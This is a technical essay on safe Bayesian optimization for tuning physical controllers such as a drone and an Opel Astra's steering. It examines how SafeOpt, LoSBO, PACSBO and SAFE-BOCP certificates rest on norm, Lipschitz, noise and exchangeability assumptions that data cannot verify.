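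Measurements by Capone and colleagues show how badly the ordinary bound can fail. On the Sarcos data set, which records the motion of a robot arm in 21 input variables, the intervals from an ordinary Gaussian process with fitted hyperparameters missed 97% to 98% of the test readings, while those from their method missed 1% to 8%. On Boston house prices, the ordinary process missed 41% to 48% and their method missed 19% to 35%. The intervals extended only about 1.4 standard deviations to each side, so even a well-calibrated method would miss roughly 16% of normally distributed readings, which explains part of the house-price figures but very little of the 97%.

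However, these experiments did not test the theorem. Capone and colleagues found the multiplier from their proof too large to be practical and replaced it with a constant, as SafeOpt's programmers had done, so the proof does not cover the intervals they used. The measured improvement comes from the shorter length scale.

### A function that is almost in the space

An engineer might object that no real machine fits a mathematical class exactly, and that being close should be enough. Bogunovic and Krause (2021) made this idea precise in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*. They assume that some function g with norm at most B differs from the true function f by at most η at every setting. The true function may have a much larger norm, or an infinite one.

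Each reading then contains a fixed error of up to η as well as the noise. In the worst case, the errors in all t readings push the prediction in the same direction, and Bogunovic and Krause prove that they move it by at most η·√(t/λ)·σ(x). That gives an interval for g. The drone flies according to f, which may differ from g by another η, so a safety margin for f has to satisfy

*|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ (β + η·√(t/λ))·σ(x) + η.*

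Suppose η = 0.05 in the drone example, about 3% of the score. After the first flight, the margin at setting 0 grows from 0.57 to 0.67. The Lipschitz constant now applies to g, whose lower limit at setting 0 is 0.88. The true score at setting 0.2 could then be as low as 0.88 − 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.43, which is below the threshold. The safe set shrinks from five settings to three.

More flights do not remove the term η·√(t/λ)·σ. If the engineer repeats the same setting t times, σ falls roughly as √(λ/t), so the term stays at about η, because averaging many readings reduces noise but not a fixed error.

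The engineer must also know η. For many kernels, including the squared exponential, every continuous function on a closed, bounded range of settings satisfies the assumption for any η above zero if B is large enough. But the required B may be enormous, and the engineer does not know its value, so the engineer still has the problem of choosing B and must now choose η together with it.

Bogunovic and Krause have an algorithm that works without knowing η, but its guarantee concerns *regret*, the total shortfall from the best possible score over all trials. They prove that misspecification adds regret at most proportional to η·T·√γ over T trials, where γ is the maximum information gain, and that regret proportional to η·T is unavoidable in general. Their proof of the second result uses a function that is zero everywhere except for a spike at one point. No algorithm will find the spike, so every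 algorithm loses the same amount on every trial.

A limit on regret does not prevent unsafe trials. Suppose that the best possible drone score is 1.6, the safety threshold is 0.5, and the total regret over 1,000 flights is at most 10, a low average of 0.01 per flight. A flight just below the threshold adds slightly more than 1.1 to the regret, so nine such flights could occur within the limit. A hidden spike in the score that nobody ever tries raises regret without endangering the drone, whereas one visit to a hidden pit adds little regret but may destroy the drone.

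The algorithm that is not given η depends on this difference. It uses the ordinary intervals, which may now be false, so it may discard the best setting. The proof shows that a nearly optimal setting always remains, which is enough to limit regret. But if a false interval sends the drone to an unsafe setting, later choices cannot undo the violation. Fiedler and colleagues therefore warn that methods of this kind may try unsafe settings while searching.

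### Noise that is larger than stated

The noise scale R multiplies the second part of β, so an engineer who enters a third of the true scale gets a third of the required allowance for noise. If the drone's readings have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the engineer enters R = 0.1, the allowance is 3.7 instead of 11.2.

If the true score at setting 0 is 1.5, the certified lower limit is too high whenever the first reading is at least 0.59 above the truth. With normal noise and the assumed standard deviation of 0.1, this happens about twice in a billion first flights, so the bound has a good deal of slack when its assumptions hold. If the standard deviation is actually 0.3, it happens in 2.5% of first flights, which already exceeds the 1% that the guarantee allows for the whole search.

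### Errors that depend on one another

The theorem also requires each new error to average zero, whatever happened in earlier trials. Suppose the engineer flies the drone 100 times at setting 0 in one afternoon, which reduces the theorem's margin there to 0.063. But half of the noise variance comes from the air temperature, which stays the same all afternoon and changes from day to day. Each reading still has the standard deviation of 0.1 that the engineer stated.

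The average of the 100 readings now has a standard deviation of 0.071, instead of the 0.010 that independent errors would have given. The margin is too small on about 38% of such afternoons, and in half of these cases the certified lower limit is too high. More flights on the same day shrink the margin further but don't reduce the shared error, so the failure rate rises.

The proof fails at the step that uses the gambler's fortune. If the first ten readings on a warm day were too high, the eleventh probably will be too, so the gambler can bet on the next error with an advantage. The games are then no longer fair, so Ville's inequality does not apply.

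### Heavy tails

Noise has heavy tails if very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. No value of R then satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition, so the engineer cannot fix the bound by increasing R.

A single bad reading can lead SafeOpt to admit unsafe settings. Suppose the drone's true score at setting 0 is 0.8, but a sensor glitch produces a reading of 1.9. The Gaussian process predicts 1.88, and the margin is still the usual 0.57 because σ does not depend on the reading. The lower limit is therefore 1.31, and with L = 2 SafeOpt admits every setting out to 0.4. A function that satisfies the norm bound of 2 and equals 0.8 at setting 0 may be as low as 0.03 at 0.4.

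Later readings do not correct the error. SafeOpt intersects each interval with the earlier ones, so the lower limit at setting 0 stays at 1.31 even if the second flight there gives exactly 0.8. In the version that Fiedler and colleagues tested, a setting also never leaves the safe set once it has entered.

The margin must be much wider if the noise is known only to have a finite variance. *Data-Driven Upper Confidence Bounds with Near-Optimal Regret for Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2024) compares this case with sub-Gaussian noise for a simple average of readings. With sub-Gaussian noise, a margin of 3.3 standard deviations of the average is enough for δ = 0.01, and 5.4 for δ = one in a million. With only a finite variance, the available tool is Chebyshev's inequality, which requires 10 and 1,000 standard deviations. The guarantee therefore depends more on what the engineer assumes about rare errors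 as the permitted risk δ gets smaller. A better proof for the same average would not solve the problem, because for every sample size and every δ there is a noise distribution on which the average performs poorly.

*Optimal Order Simple Regret for Gaussian Process Bandits* (2021) covers a class of noise between these cases, called "light-tailed", which includes exponentially distributed errors. The interval then grows by a factor on the order of √log(1/δ), which is about 2 for δ = 0.01 and 4 for δ = 0.000001. But the theorem holds only if the user chooses the settings without looking at the noisy results, which rules out SafeOpt.

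Most other work on heavy tails has aimed at good average performance. *Bayesian Optimization under Heavy-tailed Payoffs* (2019) shows that existing methods fail under heavy-tailed noise and gives replacements with proven regret bounds. *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2025) strengthens the bounds for Matérn kernels, so that regret per trial tends to zero even for some noise with infinite variance. Like the bounds of Bogunovic and Krause, these results do not rule out unsafe trials.

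*On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) addresses the error bound itself, which is closer to what a safety certificate needs. It also keeps the usual prediction based on squared errors, which it acknowledges can be sensitive to outliers when the noise is heavy-tailed. Suitable smoothing gives some protection, but the paper leaves more robust predictions, such as those based on medians of group averages, to other work.

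*On Kernelized Multi-Armed Bandits with Constraints* (2022) tested its algorithms on real data with heavy tails, even though its theory, like all the theory in this area at the time, required sub-Gaussian noise. Over 10,000 rounds, one algorithm averaged 21 constraint violations and a second averaged 47. Those might be good results for a recommendation system, but the first violation could destroy a drone.

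## Can data show that the assumptions hold?

Suppose a machine's dial turns continuously from 0 to 1 and the engineer has a perfect instrument. The engineer measures the score at 101 settings, 0.01 apart, and reads 0.6 every time. With a safety threshold of 0.5, the machine looks safe at every setting.

But the score might fall from 0.6 at setting 0.50 to 0.35 at 0.505 and climb back to 0.6 at 0.51. This dip has a slope of 50 and a depth of 50 × 0.005 = 0.25. It fits between two neighbouring readings, so all 101 readings are the same with or without it, and no analysis of them can reveal it. Taking ten times as many readings would not rule out a dip this deep, because one with a slope of 500 would still fit between two neighbouring readings.

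Exact readings give a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant L, which is the steepest slope between any two of them. They never give an upper limit, because the score could always dip more steeply between readings, so the engineer has to get that limit from another source. If the engineer knows from physics that L is at most 3, the score can drop by no more than 3 × 0.005 = 0.015 between two adjacent readings, and the same 101 readings prove the whole range safe.

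SafeOpt uses earlier readings to pick each new setting, but a finite number of readings alone, even exact ones, cannot rule out a dip between the settings it tried. A dip confined to one of those gaps would have left every reading unchanged, so SafeOpt would have made the same choices.

### What a dip costs in the RKHS norm

The norm bound B has the same problem. Of all the functions in a kernel's space that pass through a set of exact readings, the one with the smallest norm is the Gaussian process's own prediction μ, calculated with no noise. If the true function differs from μ by an amount d at some untried setting z, then

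*‖f‖² ≥ ‖μ‖² + d² / σ²(z),*

and for each d some function reaches this limit exactly. The readings fix μ and σ but leave d open, so they give the norm a lower limit, ‖μ‖, and no upper one.

In the drone example, an exact reading of 1.5 at setting 0 gives μ = 1.47 and σ = 0.198 at setting 0.2. With B = 2, the score at 0.2 must lie between 1.21 and 1.73. With B = 5.6, it may be anywhere from 0.40 to 2.54, and the lower end of that range is unsafe. The reading is the same in both cases, so an algorithm that estimates the norm from data, such as that of Tokmak and colleagues, needs a further assumption about what kind of function the machine has.

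The length scale determines whether a hidden dip requires an implausibly large norm. With 101 readings and a squared exponential kernel of length scale 1, the term d/σ(z) for a dip of 0.25 midway between two readings has more than a hundred digits. With a length scale of 0.005, it is about 0.43. An engineer who is certain that the length scale is 1 can dismiss the dip, but readings 0.01 apart contain no information about how fast the score varies within a gap.

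### Why intervals cannot adapt to smoothness

Real readings are noisy, so two functions need not agree at the tried settings to be confused with each other. It is enough that they produce similar data. Low (1997), in *On nonparametric confidence intervals*, turns this into an inequality. Let f₀ be the true function and f₁ another one that the engineer has not ruled out. Let ε measure how different their data are, from 0 if the data have the same distribution to 2 if they never overlap. Suppose that an interval for the score at setting z contains the truth with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever function in the permitted class is true. If the class is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of two of its members, then under f₀

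*average length ≥ (1 − δ − ε/4) · |f₁(z) − f₀(z)|.*

Low proves this by moving gradually from f₀ to f₁ through mixtures of the two. When the data come from one of these mixtures, the interval contains the mixture's value at z with probability at least 1 − δ. Data from f₀ are so similar that the interval must contain that value almost as often when f₀ is true. This holds for every value between f₀(z) and f₁(z), so under f₀ the interval covers, on average, nearly the whole distance between them.

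For the flat score and the dip, ε is 0 and the distance is 0.25. Any interval that is 99% reliable for both, and for the shallower dips between them, must have an average length of at least 0.2475 at setting 0.505, even if the machine's score is flat. Assuming a larger norm bound also widens the interval, regardless of how the machine behaves. This is why the SafeOpt runs with an assumed norm of 20 so often failed to start, and why a better analysis of the same readings could not have got all of them to start.

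Low also shows that if the engineer cannot exclude functions with only k derivatives, the interval shrinks no faster than n^(−k/(2k+1)) for n readings, even if the true function is infinitely smooth. With k = 1, making the interval ten times narrower takes a thousand times as many readings. If the engineer could rely on a very high degree of smoothness, it would take little more than a hundred times as many. Prediction does not suffer in the same way, because some methods predict about as well as if the smoothness were known in advance. But Low points out that statisticians may have no way to tell from the data how large the error is.

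Safety requires a statement about all settings at once, which is a confidence band. Hoffmann and Nickl (2011), in *On adaptive inference and confidence bands*, consider a class of rough functions and, inside it, a class of smoother ones. Write w(n) for the width that a band needs when the engineer knows that the function is smooth. They restate a theorem of Low's: if a band is valid for the whole rough class, then

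*(largest average width over the smooth functions) / w(n) → ∞ as n grows.*

Hoffmann and Nickl explain why with a test of whether a function is flat everywhere or flat except for one small bump at an unknown place. Suppose a band were valid for rough functions and as narrow as smooth ones allow. The test rejects flatness whenever the band contains a bumped function. If the function is flat, the band is usually too narrow to contain a bumped one as well, so the test errs with probability about δ. If there is a bump, the band contains the bumped function with probability at least 1 − δ, so the test errs with probability at most about δ. The two error probabilities add up to about 2δ. But the bump can be so small, and its possible places so many, that the error probabilities of any test add up to about 1, no better than ignoring the data. This is a contradiction when δ is below one half, so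 the band cannot exist.

Their proof is for probability densities. Massé and Meiniel's *Adaptive confidence bands in the nonparametric fixed design regression model* (2012) adapts it to noisy readings at evenly spaced settings, as in the dip example.

An engineer can get a band that is both valid and narrow by excluding, before seeing any data, the rough functions that lie too close to smooth ones. Hoffmann and Nickl calculate how wide this excluded zone must be. The zone shrinks as readings accumulate, so for each function the band is valid after some number of readings. They call such a band "dishonest" because that number depends on the unknown function, so the engineer can't tell whether it has been reached. They also show that no band can have the best width for every size of norm unless the engineer knows a bound on the norm, which data cannot reliably supply.

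Knowing a function's shape sometimes avoids the difficulty. Low mentions intervals that adapt when the function is monotone, meaning it only rises or only falls. If the score can only fall as the dial turns, it cannot dip between two equal readings.

### Self-similar functions

Statisticians have tried to make adaptive bands possible while excluding as few functions as they can. Giné and Nickl (2010), in *Confidence bands in density estimation*, exclude functions that are not *self-similar*, and Bull (2011), in *Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions*, weakens their condition. Bull splits the function into components at different levels of detail, where level j contains features about 2^(−j) wide. The function is self-similar if, in every range of levels from j to ρj, at least one component reaches a fixed fraction of the largest size that its smoothness class allows.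 A function that is rough at fine scales must then also be rough at coarser ones, so the engineer can measure roughness at the coarse scales and infer it at the fine ones.

Bull proves that this condition is sufficient and, in a precise sense, necessary. If the ratio ρ is allowed to grow without limit from level to level, so that rough features become ever rarer, no adaptive band exists, even if the engineer knows a bound on the norm. Self-similarity makes a valid band possible, but not every method produces one. The fitted Gaussian process priors that Hadji and Szabó studied fail on self-similar functions.

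Data can refute self-similarity, for a given fraction and ratio, by showing strong features at one scale and none across a wide range of finer scales. But no finite set of readings can confirm it, because the condition covers every level and the readings reach only the first few. The flat score with one narrow dip violates the condition because it has a sharp feature at a fine scale and nothing at the intermediate scales, but nobody could tell this from the 101 readings.

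Bull argues that the excluded functions are exceptional, because a function drawn at random in a natural way is self-similar with probability 1. However, the draw builds in similar roughness at all scales by giving each scale its own independent components, spread over the full size that the class allows. An engineer whose machine runs smoothly except for a violent resonance in one narrow range of speeds has no reason to regard the machine's response as such a draw. Bull leaves the fraction and the ratio to expert knowledge or convention, and says that their suitability for practical inference needs further study.

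### Averages and rare events

The certificate applies to the average score at a setting, and drawing conclusions about an average from data itself requires an assumption. If the drone at setting 0 scores about 1.5 on nearly every flight, but one flight in 100,000 does enough damage to score −150,000, the true average is about 0. A series of 1,000 flights has a 99% chance of including none of these disasters, in which case the engineer's records look just like those of a drone with an average of 1.5.

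We can choose the disaster's probability and size so that it moves the average to any value, yet is as unlikely as we like to show up in any given number of flights. An interval that is reliable for every such drone therefore has to allow for every average. Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved a result of this kind in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, and Romano and Wolf (2000) state a strong form of it in *Finite sample nonparametric inference and large sample efficiency*. The strong form covers the class of all distributions whose moments (the averages of the readings, their squares, their cubes and so on) are all finite. If an interval is certain to have finite length under even one of these distributions, its guaranteed probability of containing the mean, over the whole class, is zero.

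A known limit on the readings makes the intervals useful again. If scores always lie between 0 and 2, Hoeffding's formula gives a 99% margin of 0.10 for the average of 1,000 flights. If they can go down to −150,000, the margin is about 7,700. *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) points out that Hoeffding's margin is wider than necessary for many distributions, but a narrower one still requires a known range or some other restriction on the tails. For safety, a limit on how bad the readings can get can be enough, though the engineer has to justify it. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) assumes only that the data are never negative. Rare extreme readings can then only raise the average, so they do not undermine a claim that it exceeds a threshold.

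Standard methods can fail even when the range of the data is known. Suppose the drone crashes in one flight out of 2,000, and the engineer records 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. 100 flights have a 95% chance of including no crash. The bootstrap, a popular way to compute confidence intervals, repeatedly redraws the recorded data at random. From 100 zeros it can only draw zeros, so its interval is the single point 0, which misses the true rate. Romano and Wolf use this construction to show that such intervals have no guaranteed coverage at all.

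The engineer cannot reliably test whether the tails are light enough for the mean to be finite. Hawkins (1997) proves that no reliable test exists for nonnegative data, even if the tester can keep collecting data for as long as necessary before deciding. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) responds to the Bahadur–Savage result by studying the median, which extreme values hardly affect. The median suits many purposes, but the drone that does catastrophic damage has a median score of 1.5, so certifying the median does not rule out catastrophic flights.

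### What model checks can and cannot catch

Checks can still expose some false assumptions. In a *residual test*, the engineer compares the differences between readings and predictions with the noise the model allows. If the engineer has entered R = 0.1 but the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.3, then 20 repeated flights at one setting will expose the error more than 99.9% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 1%. In a *posterior predictive check*, the engineer generates artificial data sets from the fitted model and compares some feature of them, such as the largest jump between neighbouring settings, with the same feature of the real data. This check will reveal a length scale that is far too long, provided the drone has already flown on both sides of a jump.

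*Held-out calibration* goes further by giving its own guarantee. The engineer sets aside 99 readings, predicts them from the rest, and uses the largest of the 99 errors as the margin for the next reading. If the next reading arises in the same way as the 99, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so the probability that it exceeds the margin is at most 1%. The guarantee requires no kernel, norm bound or noise model.

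However, it is an average over settings. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) warns that predictions may be inaccurate for entire regions, such as a subgroup of patients, even when the average is as promised. Without further assumptions, intervals that are reliable at each individual input have infinite expected length, unless inputs repeat. In the simulation by Hadji and Szábo, the intervals failed at the function's peak but held up well at another setting, and an average can hide that kind of failure.

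*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose 1% of the drone's flights crash. Every wind might carry a 1% risk, or 1% of winds might bring the drone down every time. If no two flights meet exactly the same wind, both possibilities produce the same records. To choose between them, the engineer has to assume that similar winds carry similar risks, which is again a smoothness assumption.

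The guarantee also disappears when the next reading is of a new kind. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) contains a theorem that limits how much coverage can be lost. Each old reading adds to that limit in proportion to its weight and to how much the distribution of the data changes when it swaps places with the new reading. SafeOpt enlarges its safe set by flying at untried settings, where that change is as large as possible. With 99 old readings of equal weight, the guaranteed coverage then falls from 99% to zero. The margin may still be adequate, but the calibration is no longer evidence that it is.

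Checks fail in the tails because the data contain too few examples. If a sensor glitch occurs once in 1,000 flights, 100 flights will probably include none, and every residual will look normal. Checks also miss errors that all the measurements share, because these don't add to the scatter. In the earlier air temperature example, the scatter within one afternoon is 0.07, less than the 0.1 that the engineer entered, so the residual test passes easily. Flying on several days would expose the problem, but the engineer would have to suspect it first.

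No test of the data can detect the hidden dip, because the data have the same distribution with and without it. Any test that raises a false alarm on 1% of flat machines also raises an alarm on exactly 1% of machines with a dip.

### Checks that have to be safe themselves

An engineer who can tolerate failures can look for a dip by trying the suspicious settings. An engineer who uses SafeOpt can't, because every trial has to stay above the threshold, even one that only tests an assumption. The engineer would have to rely on the assumption being tested to decide which trials are safe.

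Cautious testing can sometimes expose a false assumption before anything goes wrong. In the earlier drone example, the score is 1.5 at setting 0 and 0.4 at setting 0.2, and the engineer wrongly believes that L = 2. If the score falls evenly, a few flights at 0.1 will average about 0.95, which implies a slope of about 5.5 and refutes L = 2. But if the score stays near 1.5 up to 0.1 and then drops sharply, the same flights look reassuring, and the next one crashes. SafeOpt would skip the cautious flights anyway and go straight to the edge of the safe set.

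Engineers can also reduce the harm a failure would do, for instance by tethering the drone or testing in a simulator. This is often the best course, and it can expose errors that no safe flight would reveal. But the certificate for free flight then depends on the assumption that a tethered or simulated drone responds to the dial as a free one does. This assumption matters most at the settings nobody has tried in free flight because the risk seemed too high.

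### Does science not work the same way?

An obvious reply is that all empirical knowledge has this form. No finite set of observations proves a law of nature, and people cross bridges whose designers assumed that untested steel behaves like tested steel. Bull takes this view of his own condition, quoting the statistician George Box's remark that "all models are wrong, but some are useful." He argues that every method excludes some functions and that his excludes only those it must.

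The reply is right that rejecting a certificate merely because it contains an assumption nobody can prove would be unreasonable, since that standard would rule out every machine. It also gives a reason to prefer some assumptions to others, because an assumption that has passed tests it could easily have failed deserves more trust than one nobody has tried to break.

But passing a test is little evidence for an assumption if the result would have been the same had the assumption been false. The 101 flat readings are very good evidence against broad dips, but they provide no evidence about narrow ones. Engineers have much more evidence about steel than readings from bridges that stood. They load sample bars until the bars break, they understand why steel fails, and they have revised their rules after collapses. A drone operator can do some of this if drones are cheap. Someone who has only one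 machine and must not damage it has to rely instead on physical knowledge of why the score cannot drop suddenly.

The reply also does not supply a number. A long record of successful extrapolation may justify flying the drone, but it does not mean that the 1% in the certificate is the probability of a crash.

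## Can safety be proved from assumptions that engineers can judge?

SafeOpt's certificate depends on an upper bound on the RKHS norm, which engineers have no good way to judge and data cannot supply. Researchers have tried replacing the norm bound with a limit on slope, estimating the norm using random functions, and dropping all smoothness assumptions while allowing some unsafe trials. Each of these approaches has a safety proof that relies on its own assumption.

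### A limit on slope and a limit on noise

Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), an algorithm by Fiedler and colleagues, needs two numbers for its safety guarantee. One is the Lipschitz constant L. The other is a noise limit E, the most by which any reading can differ from the true score. After a reading y at setting x, LoSBO adds a setting x′ to the safe set if

*y − E − L·|x − x′| ≥ h.*

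The proof is by induction. No reading is more than E too high, so the true score at x is at least y − E. The score can fall by at most L·|x − x′| between x and x′, so at x′ it is at least y − E − L·|x − x′|, which the check requires to be at least h. The starting set is safe by assumption, and every later trial uses a setting that passed this check, so every trial is safe. If the assumptions hold, this is certain, with no failure probability δ.

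Suppose the threshold is 0, the reading is 1.0, E = 0.1 and L = 3. LoSBO certifies every setting within (1.0 − 0.1)/3 = 0.3. If the true Lipschitz constant is 6, the score at the edge of that range could be as low as −0.9, and safety is guaranteed only within 0.15. If L is right but a sensor glitch made the reading 0.4 too high, the true score is 0.6 and safety is guaranteed only within 0.2. An engineer can calculate the effect of such errors by hand, but with SafeOpt, a length scale that is somewhat too long can make the norm infinite.

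LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process, but only to choose which certified setting to try next. A wrong kernel or a wrong β wastes trials but cannot make an unsafe setting count as safe, so the engineer can adjust both during the search. The proof also holds if the noise limit E differs between settings, so an engineer who knows that a sensor is noisier at high speed can enter a larger E there.

Fiedler and colleagues also ran LoSBO on the 100 functions of norm 10 on which they had tested SafeOpt. LoSBO had no unsafe runs, and 0.018% of its runs never got beyond their starting point, compared with almost a third for SafeOpt with the true norm. On average, the best setting LoSBO found scored 90.90% of the way from the safety threshold to the highest possible score, compared with 82.45% for SafeOpt with the true norm and 88.75% for SafeOpt with the unsafe shortcut β = 2.

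The comparison favours LoSBO in two ways. First, it was given a Lipschitz constant calculated from the true function, so the absence of unsafe runs illustrates the theorem but isn't evidence that LoSBO is safe when engineers have to guess L. Second, the noise was tiny, at most 0.01. Fiedler and colleagues set λ to 0.01, which with a norm of 10 gives SafeOpt a margin of about 1.0 after one reading. LoSBO's margin was only 0.02, because they set E to twice the noise limit so that readings from safe settings would not look like violations. With λ = 0.0001, which the theorem also permits, SafeOpt's margin would have been about 0.14, and SafeOpt would probably have got started more often.

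LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's guarantee of eventually finding a nearly optimal setting. The proof by Sui and colleagues requires the same intervals for certifying settings and choosing among them, but LoSBO separates the two tasks. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO sometimes fails to explore properly, although this did not happen in their experiments. Such a failure would leave the engineer with a mediocre controller but would not make the drone crash.

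### Choosing the constants for a real car

*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) extended LoSBO to several safety limits and used it to tune the steering controller of an Opel Astra driving at up to about 55 km/h. The car had to stay within 2 metres of its planned path. After a simulated sideways displacement of 1 metre, it also had to turn at less than 0.2 radians per second. Menn and colleagues accept that nobody can normally prove assumptions such as the value of a Lipschitz constant, and ask instead that practitioners be able to judge whether they are realistic.

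They chose the constants from expert knowledge and simulations. For the path limit, they used L = 4 when tuning one parameter and L = 10 when tuning three. For the turning limit, they used 1.5 in both cases, half the value from their simulation study. In 15 trials with one parameter, the car broke neither limit and its tracking improved by 70%. In 13 trials with three parameters, it again broke neither limit and its tracking improved by 28%.

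The 28 safe trials are encouraging, but they are modest evidence that the constants were right, because a constant that is too low does no harm if the search never reaches the steep part of the function. In the simulations, a version of SafeOpt that handles several limits also had no violations, so the study does not show that LoSBO was the safer choice for this car.

The noise limit, E, is simple to understand, but it has to cover every way in which a reading can be wrong, including errors in transmission. In one incident, a fault in the communication protocol sent some false measurements to the optimiser. Menn and colleagues report that the method coped with them, but if a false value was more than E too high, the proof did not cover what followed. An engineer who takes E from a sensor's data sheet would easily overlook this kind of error.

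### Estimating the norm from random functions

Tokmak and colleagues object that LoSBO also relies on quantities that are usually unknown, the Lipschitz constant L and the noise limit, and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating a norm. Their own method still uses the norm but estimates it during the search.

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, do this by generating thousands of random functions. Each is a weighted sum of copies of the kernel, so the computer can calculate its norm exactly. Some of the weights make the function agree with the readings so far, up to noise, and the computer draws the others at random. The functions thus represent different ways in which the machine might behave, given what the engineer has seen. The bound B is their average norm plus an allowance for having drawn only q of them:

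*allowance = (largest possible norm − smallest possible norm) · √( ln(2/δ) / 2q ).*

With more readings, the random functions become more alike and the bound tightens. In an example with a true norm of 1, the lowest B the method accepted was 5.71 with 5 readings, 2.96 with 20 and 1.71 with 50.

The theorem assumes that the true norm is no larger than the average norm of infinitely many such random functions. Under that assumption, B is at least as large as the true norm with probability 1 − δ over the computer's draws. If the machine's response is more complicated than the average random function, drawing more functions does not help, because B settles on a value that is too low. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that such cases exist, particularly when the true norm is very large, the readings are few and the computer draws its weights from too narrow a range.

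The 2025 version by Tokmak and colleagues ranks the norms and does not average them. It draws 1,000 functions, sorts them by norm, discards some of the largest and uses the largest remaining norm as B. If the true norm is like one more draw from the same distribution, it will rarely lie above nearly all the others. With the settings in their experiments, the method may discard almost 80 of the 1,000, and B is then high enough with a probability of at least 90%. (The computer's own draws could be unrepresentative, so even this statement holds only with 99% confidence.)

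The 2024 theorem covers only the norm, whereas the 2025 paper also proves that the search is safe. But the search can now fail because the norm bound B is too low or because the noise is unlucky. With δ = 0.01, the probability that every trial is safe is guaranteed to be at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. SafeOpt guarantees 99% if its norm bound is correct.

The guarantee depends on the assumption that the true norm is drawn in the same way as the norms the computer generates. Tokmak and colleagues concede that the true function is fixed, that nobody has access to the process by which nature produced it, and that they have in effect moved to a Bayesian setting. An engineer with one machine has a single draw from that process and cannot tell from it whether the machine is typical. The assumption is also hard to judge, because few engineers could say whether a drone's response resembles a sum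 of 500 kernel copies with weights between −1 and 1. That question is hardly clearer than asking for the norm itself.

In experiments, the method underestimated the norm for 2 of 200 test functions, or 1%, well below the 10% it allows. However, the test functions were also random sums of kernel copies, so the assumption was close to true by design. The method improved the controller without an unsafe trial in six simulated control tasks, including a lunar lander and a walking robot, and in 30 trials on a real pendulum.

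In another test in the 2024 paper, Tokmak and colleagues deliberately broke the assumption. The true norm was 2, and they drew the weights from a range so narrow that the random functions were much too smooth. PACSBO still stayed safe, while SafeOpt with an assumed norm of 0.4 did not. They attribute PACSBO's safety to the neural network that supplies its first estimate of the norm, and admit that the proved bound means little in this situation, so the search stayed safe because of a good estimate and not because of the theorem.

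### Exchangeable data

The ranking argument also works without norms or kernels. *Conformal prediction* applies it directly to prediction errors, as in the calibration with 99 held-out readings described earlier. Conformal prediction requires the data to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint probability distribution is the same in any order. Engineers can judge this more easily than a norm. It holds for 100 flights picked at random from the same pool, but it is doubtful if 99 flights took place in summer and the next one is in winter.

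SafeOpt's readings are not exchangeable, because SafeOpt chooses each new setting based on earlier readings. The limit on lost coverage described earlier also applies to such cases. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives this limit as a weighted sum of total variation distances. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Users can keep the sum small by giving little weight to readings from dissimilar conditions, but the paper points out that anyone who relies on the method implicitly assumes that the sum is small.

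That assumption is hard to check. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls estimating the total variation distance impractical when the probability densities are unknown. It develops other ways to estimate the loss, using unlabelled data (new inputs whose outcomes nobody has observed).

*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) tightens the limit on the loss of coverage by using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distribution curves. Suppose one sensor rounds its readings to two decimals and an otherwise identical one does not. The total variation distance between their readings is 1, the maximum, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is tiny. In one of the paper's examples, the older limit approaches 2, which is useless because coverage cannot fall by more than 1. The new limit allows an interval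 that has 90% coverage in the long run.

This is an improvement when the old and new data are similar in the relevant way. It does not help an engineer decide whether to try a setting for the first time, because estimating either distance requires readings at that setting.

### An allowed rate of unsafe trials

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, assume neither smoothness nor exchangeability. The user instead allows a fraction α of the T planned trials to be unsafe. Their algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, keeps a running balance Δ and updates it after each trial:

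*Δ ← Δ + η·(e − a).*

Here e is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 if it was safe, η is a step size, and a is a target slightly below α:

*a = (Tα − 1 − (1 − Δ₁)/η) / (T − 1),*

where Δ₁ is the starting balance, which must be below 1. The balance determines how cautious the next trial is. SAFE-BOCP sets the multiplier β so that a normal variable would lie within β standard deviations of its mean with probability Δ. When Δ reaches 1, β is infinite and only the starting set counts as safe. Trials there are safe by assumption, so the balance falls again.

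With T = 100, α = 0.1, η = 2 and Δ₁ = 0, a is 0.086. If the first trial is unsafe, Δ rises to 1.83. The algorithm then spends five trials in the starting set, each of which lowers Δ by 0.17, before it tests outside that set again with β = 2.17. However the machine behaves, at most ten trials can be unsafe.

The same rule shrinks the safety margin after safe trials. After enough of them, Δ falls to zero or below, β becomes zero, and the algorithm uses the Gaussian process's prediction with no margin. It may therefore use up much of its allowance of unsafe trials. The proof also requires a > 0, which is possible only if T·α > 1, so the engineer has to permit at least one unsafe trial. No proof could remove this requirement, because without any smoothness assumption the first step outside the starting set may always be unsafe.

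Zhang and colleagues tested the method with a kernel whose length scale was three times too long, an error that no norm bound can make up for on a continuous range. They allowed up to 30% of SAFE-BOCP's 50 trials to be unsafe, and it stayed within this limit despite the wrong kernel. SafeOpt's running share of unsafe trials was above 30% for much of the search. In another test, the kernel was right and the norm bound was high enough. SafeOpt then had no unsafe trials and reached about 83% of the best possible score. SAFE-BOCP reached 84.5% with an allowance of 10%, so the allowance gained little when the kernel was right.

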